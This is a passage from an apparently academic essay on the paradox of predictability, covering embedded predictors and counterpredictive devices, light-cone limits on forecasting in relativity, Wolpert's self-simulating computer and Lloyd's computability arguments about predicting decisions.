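This makes three equations in three unknowns, *P*, *A* and *P*\*. The first two fix *P* and *A*, and the external predictor can then always set *P*\* equal to *A*.

An embedded predictor has no separate *P*\*. To be right it needs

*P* = *A*

There are now three equations for two unknowns. The starting state and the laws determine both what the predictor will print and what the device will do. The two may match, as in a successful weather forecast, but determinism alone does not guarantee it.

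When the predictor discloses its prediction, the action depends on it. Writing this dependence as *A* = *r*(*P*), where *r* describes how the device reacts, a correct prediction has to satisfy

*P* = *r*(*P*)

For the box, *r* turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the condition becomes *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

This is compatible with determinism. Suppose the embedded predictor prints 0 whenever it fails to find a solution. Then it prints 0 and the box shows 1, and an external predictor can compute both in advance. The embedded predictor can also compute both, but it cannot print 1, because then the box would show 0.

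Rummens and Cuypers use the distinction between external and embedded predictors to correct Scriven. He said that the available information implies either a false prediction or none. They reply that in a deterministic universe it implies the true prediction, which an external predictor could derive. An embedded predictor's attempt to derive and announce that prediction fails because both acts are physical events with their own effects.

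The box cannot do the opposite of what an external predictor predicts. That would require *A* = not-*P*\*, but *P*\* equals *A*, so the box would have to do the opposite of what it does.

Rummens and Cuypers go too far when they say that equations of the form *P* = *r*(*P*) generally have no solution. With two possible actions, there are four ways to react to a prediction. A device can always show 0, always show 1, do what is predicted, or do the opposite. Only the last leaves the predictor without a correct answer. In the previous section, Ann and Beth each order the same drink whichever forecast they believe, so a correct forecast exists for each of them. Only Cath has no correct forecast. This count doesn't show how common each reaction is, but it gives no reason to expect that disclosure usually makes prediction impossible. A later section discusses how to find forecasts that stay true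 once published.

Every embedded predictor disturbs what it predicts at least slightly, but they often succeed because the disturbance is too small to matter. An astronomer who calculates where Jupiter will be next year can ignore the computer's gravitational pull. To remove the disturbance completely, a predictor would need what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information in but no influence out. Rummens and Cuypers say that no such membrane can physically exist.

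### The comparison with time travel

Ismael accepts much of this but finds the puzzle deeper than the equations suggest. She compares the box to a closed causal loop, a chain of causes that leads back to its own beginning. Her example is a rocket that the philosopher of physics John Earman described in 1972. The rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch goes on exactly when a sensor detects the probe coming back. If the rocket fires the probe, the probe arrives in the past, the switch goes on and the rocket does not fire. If the rocket does not fire, no probe arrives, the switch stays off and the rocket fires.

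A predictor that knew the complete state of a deterministic world yesterday would have information about what the box will do today. When it enters its prediction, it makes that information one of the causes of the flash, much as the rocket makes its probe one of the causes of its own launch. More computing power does not help, because the prediction would still be one of the causes of the flash.

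Physicists accept that time travel could be consistent even in cases like the rocket, but only if something goes wrong each time. The sensor might fail, or a time traveller trying to kill his grandfather might slip on a banana peel. The starting conditions would have to be just right for such accidents to happen every time. Ismael thinks it would be very surprising if an ordinary deterministic world without time travel needed restrictions like these. She concludes that the mistake is to suppose that a predictor inside the world could have the required information, an argument the next section examines.

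The comparison shows why the order of causes matters, but it can mislead. The rocket's probe arrives before it leaves, but nothing in the box runs backwards in time, and no accident has to happen to keep the story consistent. The predictor enters "green" and the box flashes red. Every part has worked as it should, but the prediction is false. An accident is necessary only if we insist that the prediction be true.

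Ismael also gives an explanation that does not need loops. If every causal route from the past to the flash passes through the prediction, the predictor has to know what it will predict before it can predict the flash. Her example is an oracle that must say whether its next answer will be "no". "Yes" is wrong because the answer was not "no", and "no" is wrong because it was. An oracle asked whether its next answer will be "yes" has the opposite problem, since either reply is correct.

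### Guessing the state of the world

Ismael argues that a predictor inside the universe cannot know the universe's complete state. Chris Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that this explains too little, because a predictor could still guess the state correctly by luck. Dorst also doubts that such knowledge is always out of reach. He imagines a small universe with clearly labelled edges that works like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A creature living there could travel around the whole grid and piece together its state at some past moment.

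In Dorst's main example, Avi guesses the past state of the universe and the laws of nature. Her envious colleague Trey plans to calculate from her guess which light a counterpredictive device will flash, and then enter the result into the device. If he calculates correctly, the device will flash a different light, so Avi's guess must have been wrong. Dorst finds it very strange that Trey's plan could have this effect, because Avi's guess concerns facts that were settled long ago.

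Dorst's solution is Humeanism about laws, the view that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view, Trey's entry and the flash are among the events summarised, so they help determine what the laws are. Dorst thinks the solution also requires denying that future events already exist. He admits that this denial looks incompatible with some of our best physics, and that how well it fits with Humeanism needs more study.

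Avi's case has a much simpler explanation. If her guess is complete, it covers Trey, his computer and the device, so to find out which light will flash, the computer has to work out what it will itself enter. Syrakos works through a similar calculation, in which a computer simulates a closed room that contains the computer itself. If it simulates the room moment by moment, it stops when it reaches its own announcement, because the announcement depends on a result it does not have yet. If it instead assumes a result and corrects it, it switches back and forth between the two answers forever. If it tries to solve for all moments at once, it finds that no history satisfies both the laws and the requirement that the announcement be true.

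Avi's guess can therefore be correct, but Trey cannot both finish the calculation correctly and enter the result. The problem comes from his plan to enter the result, and it gives us no reason to revise our view of the laws of nature.

### Whether undecidability is the cause

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers examines the resemblance to Turing's halting theorem in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021). He constructs a counterpredictive case in which undecidability is essential, and claims that undecidability underlies every example of the paradox.

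Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the claim is false because everything remains decidable in some clear examples, including the box. Anyone who knows what the predictor does when it finds no solution can work out what it will enter and which light will flash. If the predictor refuses to answer or picks a colour by a rule that looks random, it still fails to predict correctly, and someone who knows the rule can work out that it will fail. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's own example is technically correct, but considers its conditions too artificial to tell us much about people.

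Syrakos also points out that the halting theorem concerns whether a program will *ever* stop, but the question of whether the box will flash at noon concerns a known, finite period.

Still, Gijsbers has a better case when the device works out the prediction itself. Such a device runs the predictor's method on a description of itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, which is how Turing's program D is built. This defeats the method whoever uses it, so it could defeat even an external predictor that happened to use the same one. Rummens replies that an external predictor could switch to another method, and the device could not adapt because no information about an external predictor can reach it. He adds that it is unclear what powers an external predictor is supposed to have, and that philosophers should probably drop the concept.

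### Does the paradox say anything about determinism?

Syrakos thinks that the whole debate rests on confusing physical events with the meanings we give them. He describes a miniature universe with a row of five dominoes and a heavy block. When the first domino is pushed, the rest fall in turn. The block can stand in one of two slots beyond the row. In the nearer slot it props up the last domino, and in the farther slot it leaves the domino free to fall. Someone has to predict whether the last domino will fall, and they make the prediction by placing the block. To predict that the domino will fall, they must put the block in the nearer slot, and to predict that it will stand, they must put the block in the farther one.

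Every prediction is wrong, which may seem strange. Syrakos restates the task without the word "predict", as placing the block so that either it is in the nearer slot and the domino falls, or it is in the farther slot and the domino stands. The laws of the miniature universe make this impossible, and nobody would conclude anything about determinism from it. Similarly, students in a physics exam might have to predict how long a pencil will take to hit the floor by holding it for the predicted time before letting go. They will always be wrong, because the pencil takes nearly half a second to fall one metre after they let go.

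Syrakos concludes that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. He disagrees with several philosophers who hoped to use it to reconcile determinism with free will. He would like free will to exist and determinism to be false of people, but he says the paradox does not support that view either.

Ehtibar Dzhafarov (2023) disagreed in a published review of the paper's first version. He imagines an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move in exactly one hour. Because it knows it can go against any prediction it makes, it cannot settle on one. This resembles the liar paradox, in which a sentence declares itself false. But there is no fact to discover about whether the liar sentence is true, whereas in an hour the demon will in fact either move or stay still. Dzhafarov concludes that either determinism somehow stops the demon from going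 against its predictions, or determinism is compatible with unpredictability.

Syrakos is right that the box does not weaken determinism and that someone who leaves it alone can predict it perfectly. Dzhafarov is also right that the paradox illustrates the distinction Hoefer and Longley draw between determinism and predictability. His demon cannot use a sealed envelope because, as Takács points out, a predictor cannot keep a secret from itself. A demon that did not want to contradict itself would not have this problem.

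### What a silent predictor can know

The box therefore limits what a predictor can correctly disclose to it. A predictor that keeps quiet can hold the right answer in its memory, as Rummens acknowledges in his reply to Gijsbers, but it cannot reveal that answer to the device without making it false. This refines the earlier explanation he gave with Cuypers, which attributed the problem to predictions being physical events. The stored answer is physical too. A physical prediction causes trouble only if its effects reach the device and change what it does.

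A predictor can reveal a prediction without announcing it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver because of his record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully and avoid one. Rummens notes that anyone who secretly uses a prediction in dealing with the person it concerns risks revealing it in this way. The reaction may also come from somebody else. Scriven points out that a forecast of a comet's return might lead people to send up a mission to destroy it, although the comet itself doesn't react to the forecast.

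A silent prediction can still be useful. Someone who has worked out that the box will flash green at noon can bet on green with a bookmaker in another city. The bet will not make the prediction false as long as nobody who hears about it can get to the buttons before noon.

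## How much of the world a predictor can observe

A bet on which light the box will flash is safe only if nobody reaches the buttons before noon. Inspecting the box cannot establish that, because it depends on the rest of the world. Even forecasts of things that never react to a prediction depend on the rest of the world.

### Why no list of past events is enough

Ismael shows that in a deterministic universe that obeys Newton's laws, past events don't by themselves determine what happens next. Let *C* be the events that make up the history of the world up to a time *t*, and let *e* be an event a fraction of a second later. Newton's equations allow a world that contains every event in *C* but not *e*, because we can add something to *C* that changes the forces acting where *e* would have happened.

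Suppose a list describes a billiard ball rolling towards a pocket, the table, the room and everything else that anyone has ever observed. The ball will drop one second from now unless something not on the list hits the table first. Newton's laws set no speed limit, so an unlisted rock a million kilometres away can arrive in time if it travels faster than a million kilometres per second. The list is true whether or not the rock exists, so it doesn't settle whether the ball will drop.

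To settle what the ball will do, we have to add that nothing else exists, and no observer inside the world can confirm this. An observer who has found no rock within a million kilometres still doesn't know whether there are rocks farther away, however long the search continues. Gravity might reveal some rocks, since they would pull on the ball before they reached it. But Newton proved that a uniform hollow sphere of matter exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it, so even perfect measurements of gravity there would not reveal such a shell closing in.

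Ismael notes that Laplace didn't make a mistake here, because his intelligence knows the positions of *all* things. She distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. On her account, it is true in Newton's physics that the complete state of the world fixes its future. But it is false that earlier events necessitate every event, because those events alone don't include the fact that there are no others.

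*Prediction in General Relativity* (Geroch 1977) describes a case where even knowing the complete state of the world is not enough to predict its future. Two rocket ships bounce a small mass between them at ever greater speed. The bounces push the ships apart, and at the right speeds they can escape to infinity in a finite time. Newton's equations also allow the reverse, so objects that were nowhere in space when the predictor collected its data can arrive from infinity and disturb a system.

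Geroch considered assuming that there are no such intruders, but he thought this would not give real prediction, because the assumption restricts the future as well as the present. The philosopher C. D. McCoy replies in *Prediction in general relativity* (2015) that the laws of motion, which Geroch relies on, also restrict the future.

A small closed world would be an exception to Ismael's argument. Dorst's creature in the Game of Life can visit every cell of its grid, and if it knows that the grid has no outside, it knows that nothing exists beyond those cells. General relativity allows a similar exception.

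### What has had time to arrive

The speed of light limits how far away a disturbance can start and still arrive by a given time. The past light cone of an event is the set of events from which a signal no faster than light could have reached it. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth, so at noon the past light cone of an observer on Earth includes the Sun as it was at 11:51 but not as it was at 11:59.

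In Minkowski spacetime, the flat spacetime of special relativity, everything that can influence an event lies in its past light cone. If the laws are deterministic, the state of any complete cross-section of that cone fixes the event. So an observer needs to know the state of one such cross-section to be certain at noon on Monday what will happen in the same place at noon on Tuesday. The table compares what she could have learned by Monday noon with what she needs to know. A light-hour is the distance light travels in an hour, about 1.08 billion kilometres.

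| Moment of the cross-section | Distance within which she can have learned about it by Monday noon | Distance within which it can affect Tuesday noon |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | 0 light-hours | 24 light-hours |
| One day earlier | 24 light-hours | 48 light-hours |
| One week earlier | 168 light-hours | 192 light-hours |
| One year earlier | 8,760 light-hours | 8,784 light-hours |

Looking further back in time does not help, because a shell 24 light-hours thick is always missing from what the predictor can observe. Ismael writes that "as we get more future, we also get more past".

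Because no influence travels faster than light, a forecast 24 hours ahead needs the present state of everything within one light-day, or about 26 billion kilometres. This is more than five times as far as Neptune, and about as far as Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has travelled since its launch in 1977. Light from the edge of this region takes the full 24 hours to reach the predictor, so it arrives too late to use in the forecast.

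Even for a short forecast, the last of the data an observer needs arrives only at the moment being forecast. If *c* is the speed of light, a forecast for a time *T* ahead needs data from as far away as *cT*, and light takes exactly *T* to cover that distance. For a forecast one second ahead, the observer needs the state of everything within 300,000 kilometres, and the last of that data arrives one second later.

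Geroch considers an observer who sends out helpers to record every part of a region and report back. The helpers can't return faster than light, so by the time they are all back, every event their data would determine has already happened. The observer can therefore only make what Geroch calls a retrodiction, a statement about the past.

Ismael goes further and argues that no objective fact places the missing events before Monday noon, so the predictor is not just waiting for news of events that have already happened. In relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about which of two events came first when no signal could connect them. She concludes that information about the total state of the world is "information from the future". She also uses this to explain why a perfect predictor can never feed its forecast to a counterpredictive device, since the facts that determine the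 flash do not come together in one place early enough. A determinist who thinks that past, present and future are equally real can reject this view of time but must still accept the limit, because the data arrive too late either way.

### Universes where certain prediction is possible

Special relativity describes a flat spacetime, but in general relativity matter curves spacetime, and Einstein's equations allow many different overall shapes. Geroch asked in which of them an observer could collect enough data to determine an event before learning of it. Let *q* be the place and time at which the observer makes a prediction. An event *p* is in the **domain of prediction** of *q* if it meets two conditions:

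- *p* does not lie in the past of *q*.
- Every signal that could affect *p* must have passed through the past of *q*, where the observer could have recorded it.

| Spacetime | What an observer can predict under Geroch's definition |
|---|---|
| Flat spacetime | Nothing |
| Standard models of a universe with a big bang | Nothing |
| Flat spacetime with two disks cut out and the edges glued together | Some events, but none that she could travel to |
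| Einstein's static universe | Everything that happens to her, once she has seen all of space |

The result for big-bang models comes from the philosopher John Earman, whom McCoy quotes. Geroch invented the glued spacetime to show that an observer may be able to predict an event but confirm it only through later reports.

Einstein's static universe is the most favourable case. Its space is finite and has no edge, like the surface of a sphere but with three dimensions instead of two. If light takes ten years to travel all the way round, no place is more than five light-years from the observer, so after five years she has received light from every part of space as it was at the start. Nothing can come in from outside, since this space is all there is, so her data now determine everything that will happen afterwards.

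Geroch found that an observer can predict an event in her own future only in a closed universe, meaning one that contains a finite, edgeless slice of space. *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?* (Manchak 2008) also proves this.

An observer in a closed universe may still never see all of it. In de Sitter spacetime, where space can be finite and expands ever faster, light from some places never reaches the observer. Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, gives conditions under which some observer eventually sees a whole slice of the universe. Space must be finite, the state of one slice must fix everything else, and there must be no null lines. A null line is an endless light ray with no two points that a slower signal could connect. Einstein's static universe has none, because once a light ray has gone more than halfway round, a slower signal going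 the other way can reach the same place at the same time.

Nobody knows whether our universe is finite. Its expansion is accelerating, and if this continues, light that leaves galaxies far enough away today will never reach us.

### Whether the observer knows which universe she is in

Mark Hogarth (1993) used a definition much like Geroch's in *Predicting the Future in Relativistic Spacetimes*. McCoy reports that Hogarth assumed an observer has full access to everything in her past and still concluded that the prospect of predicting the future "looks pretty bleak". Manchak thinks even this is too generous. The observer in Einstein's universe has data that would fix her future, but she also has to know that her universe has that shape.

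Geroch himself had noticed the difficulty. He imagined a flat spacetime with a small ball cut out of it. Radiation could emerge from the edge of the hole, and an observer could not have predicted it from anything in the region where she collected her data. He suggested that the theory also require spacetimes to have no holes.

Manchak adds a condition to Geroch's definition. A prediction is genuine only if it would also succeed in every spacetime that contains an exact copy of the observer's past, leaving aside spacetimes that are pieces of larger ones. He then takes any spacetime and any prediction, cuts a hole near the predicted event, and joins the result to another copy so that no larger spacetime can fill the hole. The observer's past is unchanged, but her data no longer guarantee the prediction. Only events on the boundary of her past light cone can pass his test, so even the observer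 in Einstein's universe can't predict her own future.

Manchak's predictor can't rule out a missing piece of spacetime, much as Ismael's can't rule out an extra body. Manchak's construction builds on work by David Malament (1977) and Clark Glymour on spacetimes that differ overall, although no observer in them could tell which one she inhabits. In a later essay, *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (2025), Manchak argues that the universe would remain unknowable even to someone who had every possible observation from every place and time.

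McCoy objects that these definitions do not describe what physicists mean by prediction. General relativity correctly predicted the bending of starlight by the Sun, but this does not count as a prediction under Geroch's definition, because the calculation assumes more about the world than anyone had observed. He also points out that the holes in Manchak's proof are too thin to matter, since they leave the neighbouring points unchanged and every event we can measure takes up more than a point. A larger hole could spoil a forecast, but no forecast has ever failed because of one, and McCoy thinks this is a good reason not to expect such a failure.

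This is a good defence of forecasting, but it doesn't give the observer the certainty that Laplace's intelligence had. Physicists could restore determinism in general relativity by excluding spacetimes with holes, and *Determinism and General Relativity* (2020) examines whether they can justify such a restriction or have to assume it.

### Why good forecasts are still possible

McCoy also argues that the light cone is a less important boundary than it looks, because no observer has complete data even about her own past. Dust and gas scatter light on its way to her. In flat spacetime, radiation carrying a complete description would have enough gravity to curve the spacetime. Scientists therefore always fill gaps by inference, and McCoy sees no reason why they should stop at the edge of the light cone. For example, the faint radiation left over from the early universe looks nearly the same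 in every direction, so astronomers can reasonably expect the radiation that arrives tomorrow, from regions nobody has seen yet, to look the same.

Most of what lies in the unseen shell also makes very little difference. Suppose an unknown planet as heavy as Jupiter is one light-day away. In 24 hours, its gravity moves the Earth by about 70 centimetres. But it moves the Sun by almost the same amount, so the distance between them changes by less than a centimetre. Astronomers can ignore this change when they forecast an eclipse.

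A shield reduces how much the predictor has to know. Ismael points out that a predictor can complete the data for a forecast in two equivalent ways, by learning the state of the whole missing shell or by learning what will cross the observer's path in the meantime. To forecast a clock in a sealed underground laboratory, the predictor needs to know the state of the laboratory and what will come through its walls by tomorrow. If the walls stop nearly everything, the forecast will almost certainly be right, but the predictor still has to assume that the walls will hold.

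Some events can't be detected before they affect the Earth. On 27 December 2004, gamma rays from a flare on a neutron star tens of thousands of light-years away disturbed the Earth's upper atmosphere. No telescope could have shown the flare the day before, because nothing travels faster than gamma rays. Astronomers can estimate how often such flares happen, so a forecaster can give the probability of one tomorrow but can't rule it out.

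Shielding also fails for anything that depends on the exact positions of molecules, because no wall blocks gravity. A molecule of air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its direction by about 200. If the pull of an unseen object changes the direction by one part in 10⁸⁰, the molecule is going somewhere completely different after about 35 collisions, which take less than a hundred-millionth of a second. The room's temperature is still easy to forecast, for the same reason as the laptop's battery level.

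People are harder to forecast than rooms because a faint signal can change what they do. Hoefer's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mary, who notices the bright star Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. The light that reached her eye was still far outside the solar system a month before, so the state of the solar system at that time didn't fix her decision. A phone call with bad news can also change what someone does, but it normally starts on Earth. Light can travel between any two places on the Earth's surface within about a fifteenth of a second, so the speed of light hardly limits a predictor of human affairs. The harder problem is that nobody has recorded most of the relevant facts, such as what the caller is about to say, and a predictor that collected them all would still have to store them and calculate with them.

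## A computer that simulates the universe containing it

A predictor that had all the data it needed would still have to store them, calculate with them and finish before the event. Computer scientists study these demands by treating Laplace's demon as a computer. They can prove that such a computer would fail at certain tasks, but also that, under the right conditions, a computer can work out a complete state of the universe it belongs to, including the contents of its own memory.

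### A one-page proof

In 2014 the mathematician Josef Rukavicka published a one-page note, *Rejection of Laplace's Demon*, in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. The computer scientist Richard Lipton quotes its main argument in a blog post, *Laplace's Demon* (2014). Suppose that a device can predict the future. A man asks it whether he will watch television or listen to the radio that evening, and then deliberately does whichever one it did not predict. The device is wrong whatever it answers, so Rukavicka concludes that the demon cannot exist.

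This argument is the same as the one about the box with two lights, with a man in place of the crossed wires. Lipton objects that the proof assumes a fast prediction. If it takes more than a day to work out what will happen one day ahead, the man never hears the prediction in time to defy it. Even a method that is faster than events in the long run could be useless. Lipton imagines one that needs 2^(2^100) × log *T* days to predict *T* days ahead. Since log *T* grows much more slowly than *T*, the method eventually gets ahead of events, but only when *T* has more than 10^29 digits.

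Lipton also objects that the proof assumes the man is free to do the opposite, which may be what a determinist denies. A reader of his post repaired this by replacing the man with a machine that works like the box. Another reader questioned the limit of two options, because the box might predict that the man will spend the evening helping his daughter move out of her newly flooded house, and he may have no wish to prove it wrong.

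The machine removes the worry about free will but not Lipton's objection about speed. Whether a predictor can answer in time depends on how much information it has to store and how many steps it needs.

### How much a part can store

Suppose the universe consists of *N* bits and the computer is made of some of them. The computer cannot hold a bit-by-bit record of the whole universe, so it would have to compress the record. Even data that looks random can sometimes be compressed. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of π.

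Most states have no such short description. There are 2^*N* possible states of the universe, and fewer than 2^(*N* − 10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the full record. So fewer than one state in a thousand has a description that short.

Our universe may be one of the exceptions. If it is deterministic and began in a simple state, then the starting state, the laws and the time elapsed completely describe its present state. That description might fit in a computer's memory. The difficulty would then be speed, because the computer would have to calculate everything that has happened since the start to extract any information about the present.

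In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimated how much calculation simulating the universe would take by treating every physical change as a step in a computation. He found that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far, on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity also stores information.

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* explains that the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the universe could be in. The number of operations comes from the Margolus–Levitin limit, a quantum-mechanical limit on how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to a clearly different one. A typical hard disk holds about 10¹² bits, so a record of 10⁹⁰ bits would fill 10⁷⁸ disks. All the computers ever built have performed about 10³⁰ operations in total.

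Lloyd also reads his figures as lower bounds on the bits and operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole history of the universe accurately. A computer inside the universe has only a share of its matter and energy, so it has fewer bits and can perform fewer operations. On these estimates, it cannot both simulate everything exactly and keep up with events.

Real forecasters avoid the problem by leaving most things out and rounding the rest, but rounding limits how far ahead they can predict a chaotic system. In an essay about a physical version of the demon, Vastola (2020) finds that a demon with slightly inaccurate data "can see only the recent past and near future clearly".

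A larger memory, like more accurate measurements, helps little. If errors double every day, a weather model that stores each quantity to 106 binary digits instead of the common standard of 53 gains only about 53 days.

### A program that contains its own description

A computer that exactly simulates the universe containing it must also simulate itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that this makes such a simulation impossible, no matter how powerful computers become. The simulated universe would contain a simulated computer, which would have to simulate the universe again, and so on without end. This conclusion does not apply to a computer outside the universe.

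The American logician Stephen Kleene had proved a theorem in 1938 that undermines this argument. A sentence of English can show the idea:

Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it prints the instruction itself. It contains one part of its text in quotation marks and a rule for producing the rest, so it does not need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

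Kleene's recursion theorem extends this from printing to any calculation. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be anything that a program can calculate from two inputs, *x* and *y*. Then there is a program *e* that, when given *x*, calculates

*Q*(*x*, *e*)

In other words, a program can carry out any calculation that uses its own text as data, although nobody supplies that text. The proof takes three steps:

- For any program *t*, let *S*(*t*) be the program that takes an input *x* and runs *t* on the pair (*t*, *x*). Writing *S*(*t*) is a mechanical job, because it only involves copying *t* and adding a few lines.
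- Let *k* be the program that takes a pair (*t*, *x*), works out the text of *S*(*t*), and calculates *Q*(*x*, *S*(*t*)).
- Let *e* be *S*(*k*). When given *x*, *e* runs *k* on the pair (*k*, *x*), and *k* calculates *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)), which is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

Computer viruses rely on the same possibility, since a virus has to produce its own text in order to spread.

### Wolpert's self-simulating computer

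The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies Kleene's theorem to whole universes and asks whether that computer could be inside the universe it simulates.

He splits the state of a universe into two parts. The computer's state is *n*, and the state of everything else, which he calls the environment, is *w*. Time passes in steps, and a function *g* supplied by the laws gives the state after *t* steps:

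*g*(*t*, *w*₀, *n*₀) = (*w*ₜ, *n*ₜ)

Wolpert's result needs four assumptions.

- The universe is deterministic, or at least the part of it, or the simplified description of it, that the computer simulates.
- The environment has a finite number of possible states, but the computer's memory can always grow.
- An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could calculate *g*. Wolpert calls this the physical Church–Turing thesis.
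- The computer inside the universe can run any program. It starts in a known state with its program loaded, and then reads in the state of the environment.

Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions, and he mentions that cosmology might prevent any computer from growing without limit.

Now choose a time Δ*t*. The state of the universe at Δ*t* is a calculation with two inputs, the environment's starting state and the computer's starting state. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *n*\* that carries out this calculation with its own text as the second input. When given any *w*₀, it calculates

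*g*(Δ*t*, *w*₀, *n*\*)

Because the computer started with *n*\* loaded, this is the complete state of the universe at Δ*t*, including the contents of the computer's memory at that moment. The same program works for every starting state of the environment, and an ordinary program can construct it. Wolpert calls this result the self-simulation lemma.

His example is a laptop whose memory its owner can extend whenever necessary. She loads the program, enters a description of everything in the universe outside the laptop, including herself, then isolates the laptop and lets it run. It eventually stops, with the complete state of the universe at Δ*t* in its memory. The lemma assumes that she has the description she enters, but the previous section gave good reasons to think nobody could obtain it in a universe like ours.

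Wolpert's laptop can know the complete state of the universe at Δ*t* without contradicting Breuer's theorem, which says that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's states. The two seem to conflict because the state at Δ*t*, together with the laws, also fixes the present state. But the theorem requires that something outside the observer could be different while the observer's own state stayed the same. The laptop begins in one particular state and copies in everything else, so any difference outside it makes a difference inside it. This is possible because its environment is finite and its memory can grow large enough to hold the copy.

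### The answer arrives after the event

Wolpert also proved that the computer always finishes after Δ*t*, as long as the environment has more than one possible state. The computer stops when it finishes, so if it had finished by Δ*t*, its memory at Δ*t* would be its output, a complete description of the universe at Δ*t*. That description would include both the environment and the memory itself. If the memory held 1,000 digits and describing the environment took another ten, the memory would have to hold 1,010 digits, and the same contradiction arises for any finite number of digits.

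The computer avoids this problem by finishing its simulation of each moment after that moment has passed, so it describes an earlier state of its memory, when there was less in it. The delay also limits the series of computers inside computers. Suppose the simulation runs at a tenth of the speed of the real universe. After 1,000 hours, the computer has simulated the first 100 hours, the simulated computer has simulated ten, and the computer inside that simulation has simulated one. A few levels further down, there is a computer that has not finished its first step. The series would be endless only if the simulation could run for ever.

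Wolpert points out that a computer could meet his definition by doing nothing until Δ*t* and then copying down the state of the environment, which he calls cheating. He rules this out by requiring the computer to be isolated from the rest of the universe soon after it starts.

Even an isolated computer has an easy way to describe the complete state of its universe at Δ*t*. It reads in the environment's starting state and then only counts steps until Δ*t*. Its own state at Δ*t* is easy to describe, because it consists of the data it read in and the number it has counted to. Afterwards it calculates the environment's state at Δ*t* and adds this to the description. By repeating a version of this procedure, the computer can produce a series of complete states of its universe, but only after the universe has passed through each one.

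The self-simulation lemma therefore refutes the argument that recursion makes self-simulation impossible, but the simulation produces a record of the past rather than a forecast. The delay arises because the computer must describe its own memory in full. An isolated computer that simulates only its environment can finish before the events it predicts if the environment is simple enough, as in eclipse forecasting.

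Wolpert also leaves open how much longer than Δ*t* the fastest self-simulation would take. He asks whether quantum mechanics rules out self-simulation at the smallest scale, since the no-cloning theorem forbids a general method for copying an unknown quantum state. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in November 2025.

Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, which extends the halting theorem to nearly all questions about what programs compute. He shows that no algorithm can decide, for every universe of the kind he considers, whether that universe can simulate itself. He infers that we could never rule out that our universe is simulating itself accurately up to some future date and inaccurately after that. The theorem does not support this inference, because it only rules out a single method that works for all universes. People might still settle the question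 for one universe, just as they can prove that a particular program stops.

### Whether a calculation can outrun the event

The halting theorem rules out a demon that is itself a computer. A computer that could calculate the whole future of every machine with unlimited memory could tell whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can do that. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies this to decisions. It treats anything that makes decisions according to the laws of physics, such as a person, a dog or a phone's operating system, as a program that takes in a question and answers yes, answers no or never answers. No general method can predict, for every such program, whether it will reach a decision and what the decision will be. "If she is part of the universe," Lloyd concludes, "Laplace's demon must fail to predict her own actions."

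Lloyd accepts that this proof may have little practical relevance, because it allows unlimited time and real decisions have deadlines. A dog that has not decided to run away by the time another dog arrives will have to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each program a limited number of steps, *T*, and counts a program that has not answered by then as answering "no". Every answer is then predictable in principle, since anyone can run the program for *T* steps, and the remaining question is whether there is a faster way to predict it.

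Lloyd adapts Turing's proof. Suppose a program F could work out, within a time limit *T*, how any program that finishes within *T* will answer any question. A program G could then run F and do the opposite of what F predicts, as D does in the halting theorem. Since G only adds a reversal to F's work, Lloyd treats it as finishing within the limit too. F is therefore wrong about G, and any general method for predicting what programs will answer must sometimes take longer than the programs themselves.

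This argument comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. A careful proof has to account for the extra steps one program needs to simulate another, which Lloyd's sketch mostly leaves out.

Lloyd draws stronger conclusions from this theorem than it supports. He writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. The theorem shows only that a method that works for every program must sometimes be slow, which doesn't establish anything about the average. Lloyd supplies a good counterexample. When he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

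The theorem also concerns the number of steps a computation takes, not the number of seconds. If a predictor's computer runs a thousand steps for each step its subject takes, and needs only ten to simulate each of the subject's, it will finish a hundred times sooner. Lloyd allows for this when he imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works, but faster hardware does not help a system that predicts itself step by step.

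### Systems that may have no shortcut

Lloyd's theorem is about all programs at once. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has asked since the 1980s whether particular systems have shortcuts. He calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behavior using substantially less computation than running it step by step.

Two of Wolfram's favourite examples start from a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. In Rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these two statements was true:

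- Its left neighbour was black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour was black (or both were).

Both systems are deterministic, and either could run on any laptop.

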